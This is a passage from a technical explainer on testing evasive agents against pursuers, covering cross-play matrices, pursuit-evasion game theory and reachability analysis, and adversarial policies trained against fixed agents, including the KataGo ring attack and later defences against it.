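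The follow-up compares the original kind of classifier with two alternatives. The first, a classifier trained on chases that include its own switches, identified evaders better and earned more reward than the original. The second learns to select policies by trial and error and isn't required to identify the evader. It often chose a policy other than the one that matched the true evader, but it did better than both classifiers, so the most accurate identification didn't produce the best pursuit.

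### Where planning changes the outcome

The examples so far vary the evader. Eddy and colleagues also varied the relative thrust and fuel of the two spacecraft, using a simulator they call OrbitalGym. In its main pursuit game, the pursuer starts 300 metres from the evader and has 30 minutes to come within 10 metres of it. The researchers combined nine thrust ratios with ten fuel-budget ratios, giving 90 configurations. They ran 128 chases for each pairing of policies in each configuration, always from the same set of starting conditions.

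The comparison covered two groups of pursuers. The simpler group reacts to the evader's current position and velocity, and includes a chaser and an orbital interceptor that assumes the evader will coast. The other group, the planners, predict the results of hundreds of possible thrust sequences over the next ten minutes and favour the ones that work best. This requires a forecast of what the evader will do, such as coasting or fleeing at full thrust.

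Against five of the six evaders, the best planner and the best simpler pursuer performed about the same in most configurations, differing by 10 percentage points or more in at most 15 of the 90. Against an evader that flees at full thrust, fuel mattered most, because a pursuer with too little fuel cannot catch up however well it predicts.

Planning made a large difference when the contest was close. In one configuration, the evader had 10% more thrust than the pursuer but only 75% as much fuel. A planner that predicted the evader would flee caught it in 77% of chases, compared with 13% for the best simpler pursuer. In another configuration, the evader had 75% of the pursuer's thrust and 90% of its fuel. There the orbital interceptor caught it every time, while the same planner caught it only 68% of the time, even though the evader behaved exactly as the planner predicted.

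The second game, in which a guard protects the lady from a bandit as in the Kerbal games, gave a very different result. Against each of the four most dangerous bandits, the best planner improved the guard's success rate by at least 10 percentage points in 56 to 74 of the 90 configurations. Against one of these bandits, with equal thrust and fuel, an idle guard succeeded in none of the chases, the best simpler guard in 1%, and the best planner in 83%.

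Against another bandit, two of the simpler guards typically passed 35 to 40 metres away when they needed to come within 10, and unlimited fuel made no difference. A planner that expected the bandit to head for the lady came within 9 metres. This supports Arney and Peterson's point that a pursuer has grounds for a prediction when its target has a known destination.

Several details of the test reversed the ranking of the pursuers:

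- **Time limit.** From 100 metres away, the chaser caught a fleeing evader in 62% of chases within 10 minutes, while three more sophisticated pursuers caught it in at most 24%. With a limit of 15 minutes, those three caught it nearly every time and the chaser still caught it in 62%.
- **Sensors.** With equal thrust and an evader that had 75% of the pursuer's fuel, a planner caught 84% of fleeing evaders when it had perfect information. When its position estimates were wrong by 3.5 metres on average, it caught 5%. The orbital interceptor stayed near 30% in both cases.
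- **Frequency of checks.** The planners often flew past the evader at high speed. Checking for capture only at the end of each 10-second step, rather than ten times within it, lowered their catch rates by up to 69 percentage points and the simpler pursuers' by at most 8.

In the same contest, the planners led by 70 percentage points when the capture radius was 5 metres, but by 3 points when it was 50 metres.

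Looking further ahead helps a pursuer only if its information about current positions is accurate enough. With perfect information, extending the forecast from 90 seconds to 15 minutes raised the pursuer's catch rate against a fleeing evader from 9% to 89%. The best forecast length fell to 6 minutes when the sensor error was 0.1% of the distance to the evader, and to 3.5 minutes when the error was 1%. A tester who gives a pursuer with noisy sensors the longest possible forecast may therefore make it easier to escape.

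### Reading a cross-play matrix

These results all suggest that how hard a pursuer is to escape also depends on the evader and the arena, including the rules for capture. A tester can show most of this dependence in a cross-play matrix, a table that pairs every pursuer with every evader, using a separate table for each arena. The drone table above is a small example. Eddy and colleagues provide a larger one, with catch rates averaged over 25 configurations.

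| Evader | Orbital interceptor | Planner expecting flight | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coasts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Thrusts at random | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Flees at full thrust | 46% | 51% | 45% |
| Plans, expecting a chaser | 1% | 62% | 31% |
| Plans, expecting smooth feedback control | 27% | 42% | 32% |
| Tree search | 21% | 52% | 34% |

(Tree search, another planning method, explores branching sequences of moves.) For every evader, the planner is at least as hard to escape as the other two pursuers. But which evader does best depends on the pursuer. The evader that expects a chaser is almost impossible for the interceptor to catch, yet the planner catches it more often than it catches an evader that simply flees. The evader's forecast works well against the interceptor but misleads it about the planner.

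A tester who wants a single number for each pursuer can average its catch rates, but the ranking may then depend on which evaders are included. In the drone table, the average catch rates are 47% for the chaser, 72% for the guidance rule and 40% for the learned pursuer. Without the hovering evader, they become 20%, 59% and 50%, so the learned pursuer moves from last place to second. An average is meaningful only if the evaders in the table represent those the tester cares about.

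*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a policy's results in several ways, which can rank policies differently. The win rate is the share of opponents a policy beats. An Elo score, borrowed from chess, gives more credit for beating strong opponents. Robustness is the policy's worst result against any opponent, and it is often the most useful summary of an evader in a safety test.

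It also helps to separate general strength from specialisation. The catch rate of pursuer $i$ against evader $j$ can be written as

$$C_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the pursuer's general strength, $b_j$ is how easy the evader is to catch in general, and $c_{ij}$ is what remains. If the remainders are close to zero, the pursuers form a genuine scale of difficulty. In the four fixed pairings that Kalanther and colleagues tested, $\mu$ is about 38%. General strength accounts for only 3 percentage points either way and the evader for 7, but the remainder is 32 points in every cell. Almost everything depends on whether the team trained for that evader.

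Small samples also produce remainders. *Peer Pressure* (2026), a study of AI agents that attack and defend computer code, makes the same calculation with 120 attempts in each cell. The remainders varied six times as much as random sampling would explain, so some attackers really were specialists. The paper warns against simply counting how many pairs of policies change order from one opponent to another, because with noisy results about 14 of its 15 pairs would do so even if the pattern were random.

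### Rock, paper, scissors

In rock, paper, scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. Mathematicians call such a relation intransitive, and it means that the three moves can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. In a chase, the pursuer and evader have different roles, so the shortest cycle has four steps. The drone table contains one:

1. The hovering evader usually escapes the learned pursuer.
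2. The chaser always catches the hovering evader.
3. The learned evader usually escapes the chaser, mostly because the chaser crashes.
4. The learned pursuer usually catches the learned evader.

A cycle like this can make a series of pursuers repeat. For example, a tester might build a level-k series for the two-exit room, starting with an evader that always goes left. The level-1 pursuer guards left, the level-2 evader goes right, the level-3 pursuer guards right, and the level-4 evader goes left again. The level-5 pursuer is then identical to the level-1 pursuer, despite four more rounds of reasoning.

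However, a cycle between particular policies does not prove that the game has no best pursuer. In the two-exit room the cycle is unavoidable, because any pursuer that always guards the same exit loses to some evader. The cycle among the drones, by contrast, depends on a gap in the learned pursuer's training. A pursuer that could also catch a hovering target would break the cycle. Fast Response Proportional Navigation nearly does, catching the three evaders 97.5%, 68.8% and 49.2% of the time.

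Anne and colleagues looked for strong policies on both sides of a cat-and-mouse game. The cat moves twice as fast as the mouse but cannot turn sharply, and it has five seconds to catch the mouse. They evolved sets of small neural networks for each role, then ran a tournament between them. In a typical run of one of their best methods, at least one mouse escaped even the most robust cat, and at least one cat quickly caught even the most robust mouse.

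The whole set of cats did much better than any single one. For every mouse in the tournament, the set contained a cat that could catch it within about two seconds. Three well-chosen cats were enough to beat every mouse in a typical set from the same method at least once. A tester could use the same approach to choose a small group of pursuers that covers an evader's main weaknesses, instead of searching for one pursuer that is the hardest for every evader to escape.

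To find pursuers that pose different challenges, Anne and colleagues rank evaders by how hard they are for each pursuer to catch, then compare the rankings. If a chaser and an interceptor produce the same ranking, running both adds little variety to the test, however different their formulas look. Both are worth keeping if the rankings differ, even if one has a lower average catch rate.

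## When is escape possible at all?

A capture counts against an evader only if some policy could have avoided it. In the chase worked through earlier, the pursuer is twice as fast as the evader, the plane has no walls and there is no time limit. The pursuer will eventually catch every evader, so a catch rate of 100% would reflect the speeds the tester chose, not the evader's skill.

The tester needs to know which starts are escapable, meaning that some evader policy avoids capture by every pursuer that stays within the tester's limits on speed, turning and information. *Optimal Evasion from a Sensing-Limited Pursuer* (2024) calls the other starts, from which capture is inevitable, a "no-escape zone".

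### The value of a chase

Isaacs treated a chase as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the payoff is the time to capture, the pursuer tries to minimize it and the evader tries to maximize it. Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020) explain in *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* that this approach is appealing because it gives each side a guarantee that holds whatever the opponent does.

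The value of the game is the payoff when both sides play as well as possible. In the worked chase, with speeds of 2 and 1 and a starting gap of 10 units, the evader can always last 10 time units and the pursuer can always catch it within 10. The guarantees meet, so the value is 10. An evader that ran sideways and lasted 6.67 gave away a third of the time available, while one that lasted 10 played perfectly, although the pursuer caught both. (Researchers call this kind of shortfall regret, and some use it to choose tests.)

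Game theorists call a pursuit a game of degree when the question is how long the evader can last, and a game of kind when the question is whether the pursuer can force a capture at all. The solution to a game of kind is a boundary, called a barrier, between the starting positions where the pursuer can force a capture and those where it can't. A time limit creates a simple barrier. In the worked chase, a limit of 8 time units lets the evader survive if it starts more than 8 units away, but not if it starts closer.

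The same calculation applies to the particle test specified earlier, in which a pursuer with a speed of 1.3 has 5 time units to touch an evader with a speed of 1.0. If both could turn and accelerate instantly, the pursuer would close at least 1.5 units in that time, so it would always catch an evader that started within about 1.6 units of it. About 86% of random pairs of points in that square are at least that close. Inertia gives the evader more chances than this, but many captures in such a test may still be unavoidable, in which case the time to capture would be more informative than the catch rate.

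### A race to a haven

A slower evader can still escape if it has somewhere safe to go. Put the evader at (0, 0) with a speed of 1 and the pursuer at (6, 0) with a speed of 2. The evader reaches a point $(x, y)$ first if twice its own distance is less than the pursuer's:

$$4(x^2 + y^2) < (x-6)^2 + y^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (x+2)^2 + y^2 < 16$$

These points fill a circle centred at (−2, 0) with a radius of 4. A haven at (−5, 0) lies inside the circle, and the evader arrives after 5 time units, half a unit ahead of the pursuer. A haven at (−7, 0) lies outside. The evader needs 7 time units to get there and the pursuer only 6.5, so the pursuer could arrive first and wait.

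This kind of circle is named after Apollonius of Perga, and geometers knew of it some two thousand years before Isaacs used it for chases, according to *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2021). *Pursuit-evasion differential games of players with different speeds* (2022) applies the same rule to an eagle and a hare. The hare wins if its hole is inside the circle and loses if the hole is outside.

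Not every pursuer can take advantage of a winning position. If the haven is moved to (−2.1, 4.2), just outside the circle, an evader that runs straight there arrives after 4.70 time units. A chaser would need 4.89 to catch it, so the evader escapes. An interceptor catches it after 4.47, and no feint would help, because an interceptor that re-aims instantly keeps each new circle inside the old one. The start is therefore not escapable. A tester who used the chaser to decide which starts were fair would include this one and wrongly blame the agent for losing to the interceptor.

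The evader's task can also remove ways of escaping. *Flyby Distance Pursuit for Guarding a Target with an Inferior Guard* (Israeli, Shaferman and Golan, 2026) studies an evader that must attack a target defended by a slower guard. Both glide without engines and lose speed to drag, especially when they turn. The usual version of this game ends only at capture, so it has no solution if the attacker can get away. The researchers instead end the game when the attacker reaches the target, and score how close the guard came to the attacker.

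If the attacker may arrive at any speed, it can get past the guard, but its flight is long and it arrives slowly. If it must arrive at a reasonable speed, the guard can catch it under a relevant range of conditions. A tester should likewise decide whether an escape that ruins the agent's job counts as an escape. If it doesn't, the agent can escape from fewer starting conditions.

### Dodging a faster car

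A slower evader benefits when its pursuer can't turn sharply, even on an open plane. In Isaacs's best-known example, the homicidal chauffeur problem, a car tries to run over a pedestrian in an endless car park. The car is faster but has a minimum turning radius, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly.

The pedestrian's best hope is to wait until the car is close and then step aside. Let $R$ be the car's turning radius and $\gamma$ the pedestrian's speed as a fraction of the car's. While the car covers a short distance $d$, the pedestrian moves sideways by $\gamma d$, and the car can follow by turning only about $d^2/2R$. The gap is widest if the pedestrian steps aside when $d = \gamma R$, which leaves

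$$\gamma^2 R - \frac{\gamma^2 R}{2} = \frac{\gamma^2 R}{2}$$

If the capture radius is smaller than this gap, the car misses and has to come round again, and the pedestrian can repeat the manoeuvre. For a car twice as fast as the pedestrian, the gap is 12.5% of the turning radius.

The estimate is close to the exact answer. Merz (1971), in *The Homicidal Chauffeur*, worked out the solution for all combinations of speed and turning, and found more than 20 different forms of it. The car can force a capture from every start if the capture radius, divided by the turning radius, is greater than

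$$\gamma \arcsin\gamma + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2} - 1$$

| Pedestrian's speed, as a share of the car's | Capture radius needed, as a share of the turning radius |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 34% |
| 90% | 44% |

Below this threshold, the car can force a capture only from a small region in front of it. One example is a car with a turning radius of 5 metres chasing a pedestrian half as fast. If the capture radius is 0.6 metres, Merz's equations put the barrier's furthest point on the car's centre line about 1.9 metres ahead. A pedestrian who starts further away than that can dodge for ever. If the capture radius is 0.7 metres, the car can force a capture from any starting position. A tester who rounds the capture radius up by 10 centimetres could therefore change almost every capture from avoidable to unavoidable.

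The barrier bounds the region where the car can force a capture. A car that plays well can keep the pedestrian from leaving this region, and a pedestrian who starts outside can stay out by playing well. But the solution assumes that each side knows the other's limits. In *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game*, Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025) simulated a pursuer that must estimate the evader's top speed by watching it move. From some starting positions, the evader could delay capture by moving slowly at first and speeding up later.

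A steering rule with a proven guarantee can also show that capture is unavoidable, but the lack of a guarantee does not show that escape is possible. For example, against an evader with 40% of the pursuer's speed, the guarantee for the smooth rule in *Finite-Time Capture by a Dubins Pursuer Against Unknown Evader Strategies* requires a capture radius of about 2.15 turning radii. By Merz's formula, a pursuer that plays optimally needs only 0.08, so it can force capture at any radius between those figures.

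### Computing the boundary on a grid

Few chases have a formula like Merz's. For the others, the barrier can be computed numerically with reachability analysis, which works backwards from capture. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) is a tutorial on the method.

The tester first chooses the state variables, the numbers that describe the chase at one moment, and lays a grid over their possible values. Each grid point $x$ gets a starting value $g(x)$, the distance between the two agents minus the capture radius, which is zero or less at capture. The computer then updates every point again and again. In a simplified form, the update is

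$$V_{\text{new}}(x) = \min\left\{\,g(x),\ \max_a \min_b V_{\text{old}}(x')\right\}$$

where $a$ is the evader's action, $b$ is the pursuer's, and $x'$ is the state a moment later. After one update, the points with values of zero or less are those from which the pursuer can force a capture within one moment. After 100 updates, they are those from which it can do so within 100 moments. Once the values stop changing, these points make up the whole forced-capture set, and every other start is escapable.

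The order of the max and the min gives the pursuer a slight advantage by letting it respond to the evader's current action. If the method labels a start escapable, the evader can therefore escape from it, unless the grid's spacing has caused an error. The finished table also provides an ideal evader, which picks the action with the highest guaranteed value at each step.

Researchers often check their software on a chase between two vehicles with the same fixed speed and minimum turning radius. The vehicles' positions and headings make six numbers, but the game needs only three state variables: how far ahead of the pursuer the evader is, how far to the side, and which way it is pointing relative to the pursuer. Because neither vehicle is faster, the pursuer can force a capture only from a limited set of nearby starts. Merz analysed this game in 1972, so researchers can check their computed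 boundary of this set, called the barrier, against a known one. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) reports such a comparison, and the computed barrier agreed with the standard result.

With 100 grid points per variable, this game needs a million points, which a laptop can handle easily. Each additional variable multiplies that number by 100. The particle environment's square has edges, so absolute positions matter, and each agent also has a velocity. One pursuer and one evader therefore need eight variables, four for each agent, and $10^{16}$ points, which would fill 10,000 terabytes at one byte per point. Three pursuers and one evader need 16 variables and $10^{32}$ points. Bansal and colleagues survey ways to split a large problem into smaller ones, but these work only if the vehicles' equations have a suitable structure.

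### Exact opponents on street maps

The calculation is simpler if the agents move between the nodes of a network, such as the junctions on a street map. At each step, every agent moves to a neighbouring node or stays where it is. The number of states is then finite, and dynamic programming can compute an exact value for each one.

Suppose a pursuer wins by ending a step at the evader's junction or at one next to it. Every such state gets the number 0. A state gets the number 1 if the pursuer has a move that leads to a 0 whatever the evader does, 2 if it has a move that always leads to a 0 or a 1, and so on. The evader can escape from any state that never gets a number. On a dead-end street with junctions 1 to 5, the state with the pursuer at 1 and the evader at 5 gets the number 3, because the pursuer can walk to junction 4 in three steps and the evader can't get past it. On a ring road with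 eight junctions, states where the evader starts at least two junctions away never get a number, because the evader can keep moving round ahead of a single pursuer.

*Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, the source of the earlier example of an evader looping round a network, uses these tables to make training opponents and to grade the results. It trained evaders on computer-generated maps, then tested them on ten unfamiliar ones, including the streets around Times Square and the Eiffel Tower. Two exact pursuers chased each evader and caught it if either got next to it.

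The pursuers could force a capture from every start on these maps, so every evader would have had the same catch rate. Survival time is the useful measure, compared with that of the exact evader, which lasts as long as possible against the same pursuers. Near Times Square, the exact evader lasted 16.5 steps on average and the learned one 14.7. Across the ten maps, the learned evader lasted between 77% and 97% as long as the exact one.

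When both sides move at once, however, one table may not be enough to determine whether escape is possible. In the room with two exits, the evader must choose at random to play optimally. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* proves that its policies are optimal only if the game has a solution in which neither side needs to randomise.

*R2PS* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, removes this condition by letting the evader foresee the pursuers' next move. It proves that the same table is then exact. If a state has the number $d$, the pursuers can force a capture within $d$ steps but cannot force one sooner. If a state has no number, the evader can avoid capture forever.

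This standard is generous because it assumes the evader has foresight. If an evader with foresight cannot escape from a start, no ordinary evader can be sure of escaping from it. But an ordinary evader may be caught from a start where foresight would guarantee escape. In the two-exit room, an evader that knew which exit the pursuer would guard would always escape, while an ordinary one can escape at most half the time.

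Lu and colleagues tested two learned pursuers and found that the evader's foresight made a large difference to their success. The pursuers could see the evader only when it was within two steps of one of them, and they had 128 steps to get next to it. The table gives their success rates against exact evaders with and without foresight.

| Map | Evader without foresight | Evader with foresight |
|---|---|---|
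| Times Square | 100% | 95% |
| Scotland Yard (a board game) | 100% | 76% |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 90% | 38% |
| Sagrada Familia | 96% | 20% |

A separate pair of pursuers, which used the exact table and tracked where the evader might be, caught the foreseeing evader every time when they could see more than five steps away. The failures at two steps came from poor visibility and imperfect policies, and do not show that capture was impossible.

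A particular team of pursuers may do worse against another evader than against the exact one. The exact evader plans for perfect pursuers, so it does not try to exploit the mistakes of imperfect ones. Near Times Square, an evader trained specifically against the learned pursuers cut their success rate from 95% to 27%.

As with grids, adding agents quickly increases the computation needed for an exact table. A map with 1,000 junctions, two pursuers and one evader has a billion states, and Lu and colleagues needed more than two minutes to fill in its table on a laptop processor. A third pursuer would multiply the number of states by another 1,000. Sometimes a proof makes the table unnecessary. Lu and colleagues cite a 1984 proof that three pursuers who can see everything can always catch an evader on a map whose streets cross only at junctions. On such a map, no start is escapable if the tester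 uses three such pursuers and sets no time limit.

### When the pursuer's limits are unknown

All these methods require knowing the pursuer's speed, turning radius and range. A tester who wrote the pursuer knows these values, but an agent facing an unfamiliar pursuer does not.

Stagg and Peterson (2026), in *Inferring Turn-Rate-Limited Engagement Zones with Sacrificial Agents for Safe Trajectory Planning*, propose a way to estimate them. An engagement zone is the set of positions and headings from which a given pursuer can intercept a target. The idea is to fly cheap decoys towards the pursuer in straight lines and record which ones it intercepts. A computer then searches for all the combinations of position, heading, turning radius and range that fit the results, and plans a route for a more valuable vehicle that avoids every zone consistent with them. In simulation, between five and twelve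 decoys were enough to recover the pursuer's characteristics accurately. (Its speed also requires the time of each launch, because a slow pursuer that launches early can intercept the same decoys as a fast one that launches late.)

An engagement zone differs from a forced-capture set because the model assumes that the target keeps flying straight, so a target inside the zone might still escape by turning away. The method also assumes that the pursuer intercepts every decoy it can. If the pursuer let some go to hide its range, the estimated zone would be too small, and the planned route could pass within the pursuer's reach.

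### When no exact answer is available

For most chases between realistic vehicles, nobody can compute the exact forced-capture set, but a tester can still bound it from both sides. *Robust Policies for a Multiple-Pursuer Single-Evader Differential Game* (Von Moll, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) does this for several pursuers chasing one evader. It gives an evader policy that guarantees a minimum time to capture and a pursuit policy that guarantees a maximum. If the minimum is 8 and the maximum is 12, an agent caught at 7 could certainly have lasted longer, while one caught at 9 may or may not have been able to.

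In a simulated test without such proofs, a strong reference evader is the practical substitute. It runs from the same starts as the agent under test, against the same pursuers, with the same body and information. Suppose the pursuer catches the agent from 300 of 1,000 starts, and the reference evader escapes from 220 of those 300. At least 220 of the captures were avoidable. The other 80 remain undecided, because a better evader might have escaped from some of those starts.

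The number of starts from which the reference evader escapes is a lower bound on the number from which escape is possible. The tester may raise this bound by adding more reference evaders and counting a start as escapable if any of them gets away. The agent also raises it whenever it escapes from a start where every reference evader failed. The bound applies only to the pursuer in the test. Escaping a chaser does not show that the start is escapable against every allowed pursuer, as the haven at (−2.1, 4.2) illustrates.

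Against a scripted pursuer, a tester can often find a better reference by direct search. Weintraub and colleagues point out that once one side's rule is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary optimisation problem for the other side. A computer can try thousands of evasion paths against that rule, and a single successful path proves that escape was physically possible. It does not prove that an agent meeting the pursuer for the first time could have known which way to go, because the search uses the pursuer's exact rule and the agent does not know it.

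## How can one find the pursuer that a given agent handles worst?

The pursuers described so far follow formulas or learned their tactics against other evaders. To find the pursuer that a particular evader handles worst, a tester can train one directly against that evader, keeping the evader fixed. Researchers call the result an adversarial policy.

### Making the agent part of the environment

The tester freezes the agent under test, places it in the simulator, and trains a pursuer that is rewarded only when the agent fails. Since the agent no longer learns, the pursuer can treat it as a fixed part of the environment, like the walls or the laws of motion, and learn how it behaves by trial and error.

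Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, put this formally. Let $T(s, a, a_v)$ be the rule that gives the next state when the pursuer takes action $a$ and the agent takes action $a_v$ in state $s$. If the agent follows a fixed policy $\pi_v$, the pursuer faces the rule

$$T_\alpha(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(s)$$

Only the pursuer still has a choice to make, so a game for two players has become an ordinary learning problem for one.

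In the room with two exits, an evader that tosses a fair coin loses 50% of chases to any pursuer, while the one that goes left 80% of the time loses 80% to its worst pursuer. The difference of 30 percentage points is the second evader's exploitability, which is how much more often it loses to its worst pursuer than a perfect evader would. In larger games nobody can compute the worst pursuer exactly, so a trained pursuer gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

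How well the search works depends heavily on the searcher's access to the agent. With black-box access, the searcher sees only what the agent does during play. Grey-box access also lets it run the agent's network on any input, so it can check how the agent would respond in a position before steering towards it. White-box access adds the network's weights. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) uses recorded play to train an imitation of the agent alongside the opponent, which uses the imitation to forecast the agent's next moves. This method beat earlier attacks on the robot games that Gleave and colleagues used.

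The searcher also needs many trials. Gleave and colleagues trained each opponent for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. In the particle environment, 20 million steps would be 800,000 chases of 25 steps each.

Finally, the reward has to match what the tester counts as failure. Gleave and colleagues gave a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. In a chase, a pursuer rewarded only for captures would earn nothing for driving the evader into a wall. Training only from starting positions that the evader can escape also helps.

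### Losing to an opponent on the floor

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Each attack took less than 3% as many steps. One of the games, *You Shall Not Pass*, resembles a chase. A humanoid runner, the agent under test, tries to cross a line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.

The adversarial blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up. The runner usually falls over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The table gives the blocker's win rate.

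| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner does worse against an ordinary blocker when it cannot see it. But being unable to see the adversarial blocker prevents almost all of the runner's losses to it, so that blocker must be winning because of what the runner sees. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain this, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp were just as unfamiliar and won less than 1% of games.

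The attack worked less well in a sumo game, where falling over loses the bout. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of bouts, one agent fell over while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts against two other agents, fewer than ordinary opponents won. It did worse still when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the agent then observes only 15 numbers about its opponent's joints instead of 24, which leaves the attacker less to manipulate. The four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

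If the suggestion is right, an evader that sees its pursuer as a point with a position and a velocity should be hard to confuse in this way. But it can still have tactical weaknesses, like those a specially trained evader exploited in the learned pursuers on the street maps.

Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from nearly 90% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to beat the ordinary blocker. Training against both blockers reduced this loss, although the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original had, this time by lying down where the runner would trip over them.

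### Superhuman Go programs

These robots were not especially good at their games, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether a stronger agent would be safe. They used KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go. KataGo looks ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in visits. With 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

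An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo and learn little from them. The researchers therefore started theirs against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose. They had grey-box access, and the adversary used KataGo's network to predict the program's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing when the adversary would win under the rules. After KataGo was given a simple rule against premature passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new adversary, trained against the patched program, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

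The ring adversary loses to human amateurs, so it is not a strong player in general. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before KataGo loses the ring. An agent's own confidence is therefore not a reliable warning of this kind of failure. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

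KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the old adversary could not win any of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New adversaries beat all three defences. The transformer program lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

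| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No search | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| KataGo, 2022, with the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% | 14% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Program after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Program after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

Most of the new adversaries used variants of the ring, but the one in the third row got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, then used a rule against repeated positions to stop it from recovering. The defences did make attacks harder when KataGo searched more. Against the December 2023 network, another adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same work.

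*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. With this network, the attack's estimated chance of success fell from 70% to 24% in an evaluation based on 24 games by the original ring adversary. Those games came from an attack on a different program, so they can't show how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

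KataGo now has transformer networks too, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. The change is no reason to assume the weakness is gone, given what happened to the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that the program now evaluates the vast majority of the troublesome positions correctly, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved.

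The same pattern appears outside Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks by agents that are neither teammates nor opponents, like a bystander's car in a chase. Agents retrained to withstand a fixed set of these attackers failed again when the attackers were retrained and their number changed.

### Pursuers that have to obey rules

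The robots and Go programs faced opponents that could do anything the game allowed. A pursuer in a safety test often needs tighter limits. If it could jump straight to the evader's position, it would win every chase, and the tester would learn nothing.

Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, write both the agent's goal and the opponent's limits as formulas. In their grid chase, the evader is the agent under test, and its goal is to stay more than $r$ cells away from the pursuer at every step up to $k$:

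$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,k]}\,(d > r)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between them and $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times in this interval". Besides checking whether a formula like this holds, one can score the margin by which it holds. If $r$ is 2 and the pursuer's closest approach is 5 cells, the evader succeeds with a margin of 3. The reward grows as that margin shrinks, so the pursuer can learn from near misses as well as captures.

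The limits are ranked by importance, and the pursuer earns this reward only if it obeys all of them. Suppose the more important limit is on speed, the less important one is to stay inside the arena, and the reward for a chase that obeys both always lies between −10 and 10. A pursuer that leaves the arena without speeding gets −10. One that speeds gets −20 whatever else it does, so it never gains by speeding to make a capture.

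A penalty discourages violations but doesn't prevent them. In one of the driving tests below, the opponent sometimes caused crashes during training by breaking traffic rules. A tester should check every reported failure for violations and, where possible, build limits such as top speed into the simulator.

Qin and colleagues call their opponents reusable because the search produces a policy instead of a fixed list of moves. A list such as "three up, two left" might trap the evader from one start and fail from another. The researchers trained a pursuer on a 4-by-4 grid against an evader that follows a simple hand-written rule for moving away. The pursuer succeeded from 163 of the 240 possible starts (68%), while ten pursuers with random policies averaged about 10%.

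The comparison with random pursuers was meant to show that the task isn't trivial, and it does. It doesn't show that the search found anything cleverer than chasing, so a pursuer that simply chases the agent would have been a more informative baseline. With only 240 starts, a tester could compute the exact worst pursuer.

Without retraining, the same pursuer succeeded from 70% of starts on a 5-by-5 grid but only 9% on a 10-by-10 grid, where a random pursuer succeeded from 0.3%. It also did slightly better, at 72.5%, against an evader that could move three or four cells at a time. The extra speed may have handicapped the evader, because a four-cell move doesn't fit on a board four cells wide.

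The driving cases test the method in a more realistic simulator. In one, the agent under test is a cruise controller, and the opponent is the car in front, which must stay between a minimum and a maximum speed. The trained opponent caused a collision in about 55% of episodes. In the other, the opponent merges into the agent's lane and must be ahead of the agent when it does, because otherwise it could always cause a crash by driving into the agent's side. This opponent caused a collision in 71% to 76% of episodes, depending on how long it trained.

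However, a car that obeys the rules can still brake or merge in a way that no controller could handle. The tester therefore needs a reference driver to judge whether a crash was avoidable, just as a chase needs a reference evader.

### The most probable failure

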